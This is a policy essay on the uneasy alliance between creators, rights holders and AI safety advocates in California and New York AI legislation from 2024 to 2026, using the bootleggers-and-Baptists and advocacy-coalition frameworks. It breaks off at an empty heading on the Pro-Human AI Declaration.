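# Creative industries and rights holders as allies of AI safety advocates

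## Who the parties are and what each wants

Two groups have organized against the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Artists, authors, performers, record labels, film studios and publishers object that these companies copied their work to build products that now compete with them. AI safety advocates want rules against catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from AI through weapons misuse or loss of human control. Both groups mainly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Between 2024 and 2026 they sometimes signed the same letters and backed the same bills. At other times they worked separately, or one group received an offer that gave the other nothing. Ten episodes from those years offer evidence on whether creative groups keep supporting safety goals once they can meet their own demands without doing so.

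### Creators and rights holders

"The creative industries" is a misleading label for a coalition partner because it covers people with opposed interests. Creators, such as authors, illustrators, musicians and actors, make or perform the work. Rights holders own the copyright or a related right, and are often labels, studios or publishers. A self-published novelist is both, but in film and recorded music the creator and the rights holder are usually different parties.

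A license to train AI on a recording can satisfy a record label and still leave the musicians who played on it worse off than no license at all. An AI company that wants to train a music generator on a pop record negotiates with the label, which owns the recording and collects the fee. Whether a guitarist who played on the record for one afternoon gets any of that money depends on a contract that may predate such uses, and the generator may also take later session work from the guitarist. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) quoted the songwriter Tiffany Red, who asked of the labels' settlements, "where's my cut?" Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music* (2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 over licenses of this kind.

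Unions and professional associations represent creators. SAG-AFTRA represents American actors, broadcasters and other performers, and its 2023 strike was partly about AI. The Authors Guild represents writers. Trade associations represent rights holders: the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) for record labels, the Motion Picture Association (MPA) for the big film studios and streaming services, and the News/Media Alliance for newspaper, magazine and digital publishers. The Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition that includes both kinds of group. In January 2026 it called for licensing, firm enforcement and a right for creators to opt out of training, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft*. Unions and labels can both support these demands because they don't specify how labels would divide licensing fees.

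Creators also want things that copyright only partly covers. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 designers, artists, writers and programmers about consent before training, credit for the work and compensation, three demands that recur in creators' complaints. They argue that creative workers use copyright infringement as a legal ground, while the core issue is protecting their careers. If so, a payment for past copying would settle the lawsuit without addressing that concern, and some creators would have a reason to keep fighting after being paid. Concern about careers is still quite different from concern about engineered pandemics, though.

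Not all artists regard AI as an enemy. In the July 2026 version of *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein reanalyzed survey answers from 252 practicing artists in the United States. Sixty saw AI purely as a threat, 44 saw it as purely positive, and 55 (21.8%) agreed that it was both. Artists who had used AI art models were more likely to hold this mixed view (29.7%) than those who had not (10.9%). Painters and photographers dominate the sample, so it is weak evidence about actors or session musicians. But Ron Gubitz of the Music Artists Coalition, a nonprofit that advocates for musicians, took a similar position. "We're not anti-AI," he told Planet Money, adding that artists want clarity, consent and compensation. A safety group that recruits creators as opponents of AI in general will misjudge many of them.

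### Training, copyright and likeness

To train a model, a developer gathers a very large collection of text, images, audio or video and stores copies of it. For a language model, software splits the text into small units, typically fragments of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It predicts the next unit, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual unit and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of repetitions, the numbers capture patterns in the collection, and the model can generate new text. Image and music generators learn by related methods. The finished model does not store the collection as a library would, but it can sometimes reproduce passages nearly word for word.

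Outsiders rarely know what an AI model was trained on. Suno, which makes a song generator, acknowledged in court filings that it had used "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, but few developers have disclosed as much. Creators and rights holders therefore ask for training-data transparency, a duty on developers to disclose which works or sources they trained on. Without it, illustrators may not know that a developer has used their work and that they could sue.

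Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right, for a limited term, to copy, distribute and adapt a work. It covers the particular expression and leaves ideas, facts and general style free for anyone to use. Since training an AI model starts with copying, a developer without permission needs a legal defense. In the United States that defense is fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it transforms the original into something new; the nature of the work; how much the user took, though no fixed number of words or notes is safe; and the effect on the market for the original.

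American courts have not settled whether fair use covers AI training. In 2025, two federal judges ruled in cases that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta, and both rulings suggested that training on copyrighted works may be fair use. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) cautions that the rulings do not broadly protect companies from liability for how they acquired the works. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is*, the judges disagreed on whether a flood of machine-written books that copy nobody's text counts as market harm, and on whether starting from pirated copies defeats the fair use defense. The first dispute is close to the creators' real grievance, which is competition from AI generators. A court that recognizes only copying as harm has no remedy for that competition.

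On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters against the startup Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Frontier developers can argue that their cases differ because a general-purpose chatbot is very different from a search tool. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a copyright owners' group, still read the decision as a warning to them in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision "a disservice to fair use", so even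 organizations of authors disagree about what the law should be. While the fair use question stays open, both plaintiffs and developers have a reason to settle.

Unlike copyright, a likeness right protects a person's voice, face or name, and it initially belongs to that person, even if someone else owns the works they appear in. If someone uses AI to convincingly imitate a singer's voice in a new song, and the result contains none of the singer's existing recordings, the label's copyright in those recordings may not help. The singer then needs a law against digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance. Many US states have such laws, though their coverage varies, and the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal right.

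A federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same subject, and Congress can do this even if it puts little in their place. It can also set a minimum and let states go further. Preemption threatens some parties more than others. Copyright is already federal law, so a label suing over copied recordings may lose nothing if Congress preempts state AI laws. An actor who relies on a state likeness law could lose that protection unless Congress exempts or replaces such laws. Safety advocates have the most to lose because most of the binding rules they have won in the United States came from state legislatures.

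### What safety advocates ask for

Safety advocates want developers to test models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. They want each frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how the developer tests for and manages catastrophic risk. They also want developers to report serious incidents to government promptly, and to be legally liable when their carelessness contributes to a disaster. Some go further and want to restrict superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at almost every intellectual task) or ban building it.

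Five organizations recur. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The same year, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode, which began as a youth organization, works on legislation, including laws on deepfakes and catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington. ControlAI, which started in Britain, presses legislators to prevent superintelligence. These groups differ a good deal over how far to go, but a group that wants a halt and a group that wants AI to be tested, insured and well documented can back the same reporting bill.

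Set beside the creative side's demands, theirs overlap less than joint letters might suggest.

| Demand | What creators and rights holders want from it | What safety advocates want from it | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blanket preemption of state AI laws | State laws on likeness and training data survive | State safety laws survive | Shared |
| Binding law in place of voluntary promises | Developers must ask and pay | Developers must test and report | Shared in principle |
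| Disclosure by developers | Lists of works or sources used in training | Safety frameworks, test results, incident reports | Fit together |
| Liability | Damages for copying and for digital replicas | Damages for catastrophic harm | Fit together |
| Rules on digital replicas | Control over one's voice and face | Less fraud and impersonation | Fit together |
| Limits on superintelligence | For some creators, protection for human work | Protection against loss of control | Fit together for some creators |
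| Licensing of catalogs | Income that grows as AI products sell | For groups that want a halt, slower development | Can conflict |
| Federal protection for creators in exchange for preemption | A national right or payment | Nothing, and the loss of state safety laws | Conflict |

Most of the middle rows describe two rules that a legislature could pass together or separately. The clearest shared demand is to stop preemption, but Congress could win over performers by exempting state likeness laws. The licensing row concerns motives more than legal texts. A studio that earns a share of an AI product's sales has some reason to want the product to succeed. The Human Artistry Campaign has already argued that unlicensed copying endangers "America's AI superiority", a concern that seems at odds with the aims of safety advocates who want to slow the AI race.

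### Two ways to judge whether an alliance will last

Economists call an alliance between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it "bootleggers and Baptists," after Bruce Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because the closures send them customers. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed regulations for the government and met industry representatives who feared the repeal of costly rules. He concluded that industry and labor want regulators to shelter them from competition, technological change, and losses of profits and jobs, a description that fits both record labels and musicians.

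Sixteen years later Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, argued that lasting social regulation needs both Baptists, who care about the principle, and bootleggers, who care about the details. A bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. Yandle's legislative example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did producers of dirty eastern coal, who benefited whether or not the air improved. Miners of cleaner western coal lost out.

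Yandle's model of Baptists and bootleggers only partly fits this alliance. Labels and studios resemble the bootleggers fairly well, with safety advocates as the Baptists. But a single rule, the ban on Sunday liquor sales, served both of Yandle's groups, while a test for biological-weapons risk earns a record label nothing. Yandle's bootleggers also stay out of sight while the Baptists supply the moral case, whereas famous actors and musicians are often the most visible people in an AI campaign, and many act as Baptists themselves by making a moral case about consent.

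The political scientist Paul Sabatier explains coalitions by shared belief, whereas Yandle explains them by profit. Sabatier (2005), in *From Policy Implementation to Policy Change*, defines an advocacy coalition as people from various organizations who share a set of beliefs and coordinate their behavior to a significant degree. He divides these beliefs into three layers. "Deep core" beliefs concern human nature and basic values. "Policy core" beliefs apply these to a whole field of policy, and include views on whose welfare counts, how serious a problem is, and what causes it. "Secondary" beliefs concern narrower matters, such as the detailed rules of one program. Coalitions form around policy core beliefs, which members change far less easily than secondary ones.

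Sabatier sketched the advocacy coalition framework in 1986 and developed it in a 1988 paper. *Plus ça Change, Plus C’est La Même Chose* (Wellstead, 2017) reprints that paper's nine hypotheses. One predicts that when core beliefs are in dispute, allies and opponents stay fairly stable for a decade or so. Another predicts that an actor will give up secondary aspects of its beliefs before admitting weaknesses in the policy core. The danger of advanced AI is policy core for safety advocates, while most creative organizations have consent and payment as their policy core and would treat a clause on safety testing as secondary at best. Sabatier's reasoning implies that creative organizations would trade that clause away first and that safety advocates would do the same with copyright, so each side has grounds to be suspicious of the other.

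Neither prediction is certain to hold. Wellstead notes that a 2009 review of 80 applications of the framework found that defection from coalitions was "not uncommon", and that most of the studies had not tested the formal hypotheses. Three years of AI politics is also too short a period to test a claim about decades. Sabatier's framework allows for people whose beliefs extend beyond their own interests. An actor may sincerely fear loss of control over AI, and a union may come to treat addressing that fear as part of its purpose.

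The two theories suggest three questions about each episode. Did both sides want the same rule, or did they want different rules that were in the same bill? Could a legislature or a company have offered a separate deal, meaning a concession that met one partner's demand and left the other's unmet? If someone did offer a separate deal, who stayed in the alliance? The last question matters most, because a partner's loyalty is untested until it has such an offer to refuse.

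## Hollywood's support for California's SB 1047 in 2024

In September 2024, more than a hundred actors, directors, producers and musicians campaigned for California's Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill dealt with catastrophic risk from AI and did not address their professional interests in copyright, likeness or training data. The legislature had passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it.

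SB 1047 covered developers of the largest models, defined by computing power and training cost. According to a later summary by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the bill's main duties would have required a developer to adopt a safety protocol before training, install a way to shut the model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance. Developers could choose their own safeguards. But the state's attorney general could hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom...* (2024).

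Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against the bill. Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, wrote that the revised bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs."

### Three letters to the governor

SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, was the first to write to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of the bill. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published its letter along with letters from the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political action committee. The union called SB 1047 "a measured first step" and described the bill's tests and safeguards against AI-enabled disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of bioweapons. To explain its support, it wrote that "SAG-AFTRA knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses," citing deepfake pornography made without members' consent and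 the theft of performers' likenesses. SB 1047 addressed neither problem, so the union was reasoning by analogy from harm its members had already suffered to harm the public might suffer next.

According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its industry. The union's 2024 legislation tracker listed 18 other AI bills, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

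The celebrity letter followed on September 24, signed by more than 125 people from film, television and music. They included J.J. Abrams, Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda, Shonda Rhimes, Pedro Pascal and the songwriter Diane Warren. Much of SAG-AFTRA's leadership also signed, including its president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, and 12 members of its national board.

It is less clear who organized the letter. An anonymous person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written it, but The Verge named neither the writer nor an organizer. If the account is right, safety groups did not write the letter themselves, though they could still have helped circulate it. By the end of the month, the bill's sponsors were working with some of the performers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California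 Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) offered reporters interviews with five of them, including Mark Ruffalo and Sean Astin, through an email address at the Center for AI Safety.

The signers began by thanking Newsom for two bills on digital replicas that he had just signed. They then wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it’s about protecting everyone." As evidence of the danger, they cited an open letter in which over 110 current and former employees of top AI companies warned of wider access to biological weapons and of cyberattacks on infrastructure. The performers could add their fame and their past support for the governor. "We voted for you," they reminded him. Abrams had also given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and several signers had supported him when opponents tried to recall him in 2021.

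The bill's supporters in entertainment held different views of AI. Joely Fisher, SAG-AFTRA's secretary-treasurer, wanted Newsom to sign "for humanity and his legacy." The comedian Adam Conover, in a video for the campaign, dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing," but thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks. Jason George, an actor on the union's board, said he wasn't afraid of AI and just wanted guardrails. All three could support a modest bill that required testing and planning, but they might not all have supported a ban on superintelligence.

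By September 29, the sponsors counted "180+ artists (primarily from Hollywood)" among the bill's supporters. They did not explain how the number had grown by more than 50 in five days. Late signatures probably account for much of the increase, but because the sponsors counted supporters rather than signatories, the total may include artists who posted a video and never signed the letter.

The sponsors also named five unions in their coalition, but no film studio, record label or publisher. The studios' trade association, the MPA, had opposed the bills protecting performers' likenesses that Newsom signed that month, according to KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024). Hollywood's support for SB 1047 came from creators, with little involvement from rights holders.

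The third letter came from voice actors and was the only one of the three to combine a creators' demand with a safety demand. The letter, dated September 19 and hosted on the website of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024), asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on training-data transparency. Its only signatories were Tim Friedlander, NAVA's president, and Evelina Ayrapetyan, a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

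Friedlander and Ayrapetyan presented the two bills as parts of one program of transparency and accountability for technology companies. They cited a fall in public trust in AI from 50% to 35% and said both bills were already compromises. They did not mention weapons or loss of control, or voice actors' pay or the copying of recordings. Their example closest to their members' trade was a deepfake of Kamala Harris's voice in a fake campaign ad. The letter had only two signatures, one of them from a creative organization, so it is weak evidence of a coalition. The two bills were also legally separate, and Newsom signed AB 2013 but vetoed SB 1047.

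### What the order of events says about motive

On September 17, a week before the celebrity letter, Newsom signed two bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles with the union's leaders beside him. AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. Both were the union's own measures. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) reported that Crabtree-Ireland called the first bill "one of our top legislative priorities" when it passed the legislature.

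The union had written its own SB 1047 letter before that ceremony, while a replica bill was still on Newsom's desk. At that point, it may have been backing an ally's bill in the hope of getting help with its own. But the union's leaders signed a new letter a week after September 17, when they no longer needed help with the two likeness bills because Newsom had signed them and could not reverse that.

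Signing was limited evidence of commitment to SB 1047 because the signers gave up very little. Newsom had not offered the likeness bills on the condition that actors keep quiet about the safety bill, so they could support both. Refusing a likeness law that came without the safety bill would have shown a much stronger commitment, but SAG-AFTRA never faced that choice.

Performers also had reasons to support the bill that had little to do with pandemics. They were already in dispute with some of the companies it would regulate over training data and cloned voices, and ending those companies' self-regulation might make later laws easier to pass. Many actors could have shared the view of the president of the National Organization for Women, who told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

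The same person can also fear both job loss and catastrophe. After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt wrote in *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* that AI was threatening actors' livelihoods and that this had given them a "crash course" in its downsides. They called other risks "even more alarming" and quoted the 2023 statement on extinction. By their account, job loss drew them to the subject but was no longer their main reason for caring about it. That is plausible, and nothing in the record contradicts it, but public statements are poor evidence of which concern they would put first if the two conflicted.

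An anonymous person in touch with the signers told The Verge that some already felt "Newsom has played them." They suspected he had signed the replica bills with great fanfare so that the public would believe he had signed every AI bill performers cared about, and that he would then veto the "big one," SB 1047. Others still expected him to sign it.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people would use it or whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory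 analysis" of what AI systems can do. He did not dispute that the danger was real, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Wiener replied that the governor was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. His reply has some merit, since the worry about small models is a reason to regulate more developers, while the worry about basic functions is a reason to regulate less. A law could in principle meet both objections by sorting models according to measured capability or use, but Newsom did not propose one. Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not raised its concerns while the legislature could still amend the bill.

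The most telling passage for the alliance in Newsom's veto message is his statement that he had signed over a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks posed by AI." He had made the same distinction at a conference earlier that month, when he asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical and said, "I can't solve for everything." By that standard, a cloned voice was a demonstrable harm, while a pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help was still hypothetical. A politician who reasons this way can in good faith give performers what they ask for and turn down safety advocates, and can defend both decisions on the same principle.

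Celebrity support was not enough to get the bill signed. Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on a bill like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were, but that person's identity is not public.

### California's second attempt in 2025

Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt promised that they and other activists would "fight in greater numbers" when similar legislation next came up for a vote. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and within a year Wiener had written a narrower bill, SB 53, that followed many of their recommendations. It required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

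Two official analyses from that month list the organizations that had registered support. The California Senate Rules Committee verified its list on September 9, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed another for a hearing on September 11. Neither list includes SAG-AFTRA, NAVA, or any other organization of creators or rights holders.

Many of the other 2024 backers also supported SB 53. Of the five unions the sponsors had named in their SB 1047 coalition, the service employees, the ironworkers and the state labor federation registered support for the new bill, but SAG-AFTRA and the food workers' union did not. The Center for AI and Digital Policy registered support and also joined a coalition letter to Newsom, as StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reported. NAVA, its partner in the 2024 voice actors' letter,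 did not back SB 53.

These lists record only formal positions, and an organization can help a bill without registering one. SAG-AFTRA also belongs to the AFL-CIO, whose California federation supported SB 53, so it was in a sense represented indirectly. But the year before, SAG-AFTRA had written its own letter, and its president had signed another.

The union remained active on AI in 2025. In March, SAG-AFTRA (2025) announced that it was sponsoring AB 412, a bill on developers' use of copyrighted material in training. CalMatters' *Screen Actors Guild*, a log of testimony by the union's lobbyist, shows three appearances at hearings that year, on deepfakes, AB 412 and tax credits for film production, but none on SB 53. In October, Newsom signed another likeness law, SB 683. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’ With New Law* reported that Crabtree-Ireland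 and the union's new president, Sean Astin, thanked him. A year earlier, Astin had written Newsom a detailed personal letter in favor of SB 1047.

It seems more likely that the union spent its time on its own unmet demands than that performers lost interest in safety once they got their likeness laws. Politico described 2025 as a disappointing year for copyright protection in California and reported that entertainment workers were pleading with legislators for help. The union also had other business with the governor. Four weeks after the SB 1047 veto, Crabtree-Ireland stood beside Newsom at a press conference on a large expansion of the state's film tax credit.

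SB 53 also had less need of celebrity support than SB 1047, because it followed a report the governor had commissioned and Anthropic supported it outright. Its sponsors may not have asked Hollywood for help. The National Organization for Women, another prominent backer in 2024, is also missing from the 2025 lists of supporters, though it had no copyright bill competing for its attention. Whatever the cause, SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 did not automatically carry over to SB 53.

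Legislative analyses rarely list individuals, so they don't show what the 180 artists did. There is no record of a second open letter from them, for SB 53 or for any similar bill that year. A campaign on the scale of 2024 would have been noticed, though an individual post in favor of SB 53 could easily have been missed. Some of the artists stayed active on other AI issues. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt both signed the petition *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*. Gordon-Levitt also attacked Newsom in a video for vetoing a bill to protect children from AI companions, mxdwn reported.

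### New York's RAISE Act

Events in New York followed much the same order, except that the performers' union never joined the safety campaign. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in spring 2025, with requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports similar to those in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then took months to decide on it.

On August 14 SAG-AFTRA sent Hochul two letters about AI. In the first, Rebecca Damon (2025), who runs the union's New York local, and the union's general counsel asked Hochul to sign a bill requiring consent for digital replicas of dead performers. They noted that studios, labels, social media platforms and AI model developers all supported the framework behind it. They did not mention RAISE. In the second letter, SAG-AFTRA (2025) supported a bill that makes advertisers disclose when they use a "synthetic performer,"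 a digitally created figure that looks human. There is no record of a SAG-AFTRA letter supporting RAISE.

Hochul signed both performers' bills at the union's New York office on December 11, according to LaborPress' *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA NY Office* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that she signed RAISE eight days later, after negotiations over its terms. The union had four months in which it could have used its goodwill with her to support the safety bill.

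Dance/NYC, a small organization for dance workers, is the only creative organization on record as campaigning for RAISE. Its *Advocacy Alert* (2025) asked readers in November to email the governor. The alert accurately described the bill as a set of rules for managing high-risk AI systems, but the reason it gave for supporting the bill was that dancers need safeguards to protect their "valuable creative labor from theft and replacement." RAISE had no rule against either. Dance/NYC seems to have understood this, since it presented the bill as groundwork for stronger protections for cultural workers later on, which the bill's sponsors had no obligation to deliver.

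Parents were the public face of the New York campaign. On December 12 the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2025) published a letter to Hochul from New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. When she signed the bill a week later, Tech Oversight Project credited parents and the bill's two authors with pushing it "over the finish line."

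## Three campaigns by creative organizations in 2025 and 2026

SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the campaigns for SB 53 and RAISE, but performers and other creators kept organizing around AI and put their names to three public texts between December 2025 and March 2026. A group of film and television professionals announced the Creators Coalition on AI on December 16. On January 22, the Human Artistry Campaign launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation," a protest against unlicensed training. On March 4, the Future of Life Institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which SAG-AFTRA endorsed alongside ControlAI and PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems.

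Only the declaration contains the demands that matter most to safety advocates, and it was a safety group that set it in motion.

| Subject | Stealing Isn't Innovation | Creators Coalition on AI | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on creative work | Licenses, enforcement and a right to opt out | Transparency, consent and compensation | No principle on copyright; a right to delete personal data from training sets |
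| Deepfakes and machine-made content | Cited as a result of unlicensed copying | Safeguards against misuse and deepfakes | Labels on content that people could mistake for human work |
| Jobs | Cited as a reason to stop the copying | Job protection and help with transitions | Shared prosperity and democratic control over major changes to work |
| Company liability | For copyright infringement | Not among its four goals | For defects, false claims and inadequate safety controls |
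| Superintelligence | No demand | Not among its four goals | Prohibition until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it |

### Stealing Isn't Innovation

The Human Artistry Campaign objects to how developers got their training data. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* quoted the campaign's charge that technology companies "copied a massive amount of creative content online" without permission or payment. By IPWatchdog's count, nearly 800 creators backed the campaign. They included Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett, R.E.M. and Fran Drescher, who had signed the SB 1047 letter as president of SAG-AFTRA.

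The organizers also warned of wider dangers, including misinformation, deepfakes, "AI slop" and model collapse, the loss of quality that can follow when developers train models on other models' output. Without creators, they predicted, there would be "a world without original human creations." None of these dangers involves weapons or loss of control. The organizers blamed all of them on unlicensed copying, which is doubtful for deepfakes, because a video generator trained only on licensed footage could still produce a fake speech by a senator. Model collapse would make AI less capable, which some safety advocates would welcome.

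The campaign cited existing licensing deals as proof that AI companies can pay. Developers could therefore satisfy many of the signers by making more such deals. The demand for an opt-out is harder to satisfy this way, since some creators would refuse at any price. But even if the campaign won everything it asked for, the rules on catastrophic risk would not change.

The MPA, the studios' association, did not take part. Black Enterprise's *Jennifer Hudson, The Roots, Jimmy Jam Among 800 Hollywood Creatives* named the RIAA, SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Directors Guild of America as members of the coalition behind the campaign, and called the MPA "notably absent." The MPA also objects to unlicensed use of its members' work. According to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026), it had demanded that OpenAI curb copyrighted films and characters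 on the video generator Sora 2. A couple of months later Disney, a large MPA member, agreed to let Sora users generate some of its characters. The reason for the MPA's absence is unclear. It may have hesitated to call AI companies thieves a few weeks after Disney made a deal with one, but this is only a guess.

Creative organizations can move quickly from a general statement to supporting a particular bill when the bill addresses their own demands. On February 11, less than three weeks after the campaign's launch, Senator Schiff's office (2026) published statements from the National Music Publishers' Association and the Songwriters Guild of America in support of the CLEAR Act, a bill on training-data transparency. The guild gave its support "in principle" on behalf of 5,000 members and their heirs. The campaign may have played no part in these endorsements, since such groups had wanted disclosure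 for years. Still, telling a sponsor that it supports a specific bill, as these groups did, is the ordinary next step for an organization that wants a law.

### The Creators Coalition on AI

The Creators Coalition on AI has a broader program than the Human Artistry Campaign. Its 18 founders include the director Daniel Kwan and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and it launched with more than 500 signatories. The coalition's four goals are transparency, consent and compensation for the use of people's work and data; job protection and planning for workers displaced by AI; safeguards against misuse and deepfakes; and the preservation of human authorship.

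The founders do not oppose AI itself. In *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, a video from his creative company HitRecord, Gordon-Levitt said that creators faced a threat "not from generative AI as a technology, but from the unethical business practices" of many big developers. downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam* quoted a similar line from the coalition's website: "This is not a full rejection of AI."

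Most safety advocates see the problem differently. If the threat is a business practice, a company that asks permission, pays and protects jobs has removed it. A safety advocate would still worry about that company's next model, because a developer can treat artists well and build something it can't control. The two groups disagree about the cause of the problem, which Sabatier would class as a policy core belief, and such beliefs are slow to change.

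The founders don't all agree. In HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*, a recorded conversation from January 2026, Kwan and Gordon-Levitt argued about how fast the AI industry should move. Kwan contrasted people who want to move fast and break things with those who want to slow down and get AI right. Gordon-Levitt said he usually bristled at talk of slowing down and thought the industry could go fast as long as somebody was steering. Kwan also described an arms race among companies and nations and hoped for global coordination to counter it, which is close to what many safety advocates say. Gordon-Levitt thought the geopolitical race was largely an excuse for businesses to make money and gather power.

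Both rejected an outright ban on generative AI. Kwan said that bans on technology never work and that anyone who asked for one would get "laughed out of the rooms" where executives make decisions. They were talking about tools that film studios already use, so their position does not strictly conflict with wanting to prohibit superintelligence. Gordon-Levitt endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes such a prohibition.

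Kwan also said that a separate deal could break up his coalition. He expected executives to solve the copyright problem with or without the coalition, because it affected their profits. He predicted that everyone would then declare AI ethical and that "a lot of that energy and leverage and power will suddenly dissipate." He and Gordon-Levitt doubted that money from such a deal would reach the right people. Studios own most of the copyrights in Kwan's films, and a costume designer or lighting technician usually owns none.

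Kwan's answer was to campaign for everything at once, so that a copyright payout would not end negotiations over jobs, deepfakes and human storytelling. He admitted that this was "too much of a scope." The plan is sensible for a coalition that fears winning on one issue too early, but its success depends on whether the other side has to accept the whole package. Newsom didn't have to in 2024, when he signed the voice actors' transparency bill and vetoed SB 1047. Kwan's package also leaves out tests for dangerous capabilities. Even if the package stayed intact and kept creators fighting for film crews and against deepfakes after a copyright settlement, safety advocates would still have to persuade them to care about the safety issues it omits.

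Some of the coalition's members have a commercial interest in its first goal. Kwan acknowledged that two of them had started an AI company whose models use only licensed material, and that this made the technology slower and perhaps not as good. He defended including them by saying that they shared the coalition's values and understood how AI works. That may well be true, but they also fit Yandle's description of a bootlegger, since a company that already pays for its data would benefit if the law made its competitors pay too.

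Since its launch, the coalition has mostly brought people together. By January it had gathered leaders of the directors', writers' and actors' unions in one room with those of IATSE, which represents film and stage crews, the Teamsters and a producers' group. Kwan described a strategy of uniting creators, building new standards, linking up with other professions such as teachers and doctors, and using lawsuits, legislation (especially in the states) and public pressure against companies that ignore the standards. Everyone at the coalition was then a volunteer, and it was looking for an executive director and funding. Sundance Collab's *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)* (2026) records the first of the coalition's planned quarterly public updates, which the producer Ted Tremper gave in June. Meetings and talks are a reasonable start for an unpaid organization, but it would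 need much more to sue a frontier developer or lobby a legislature for a year.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

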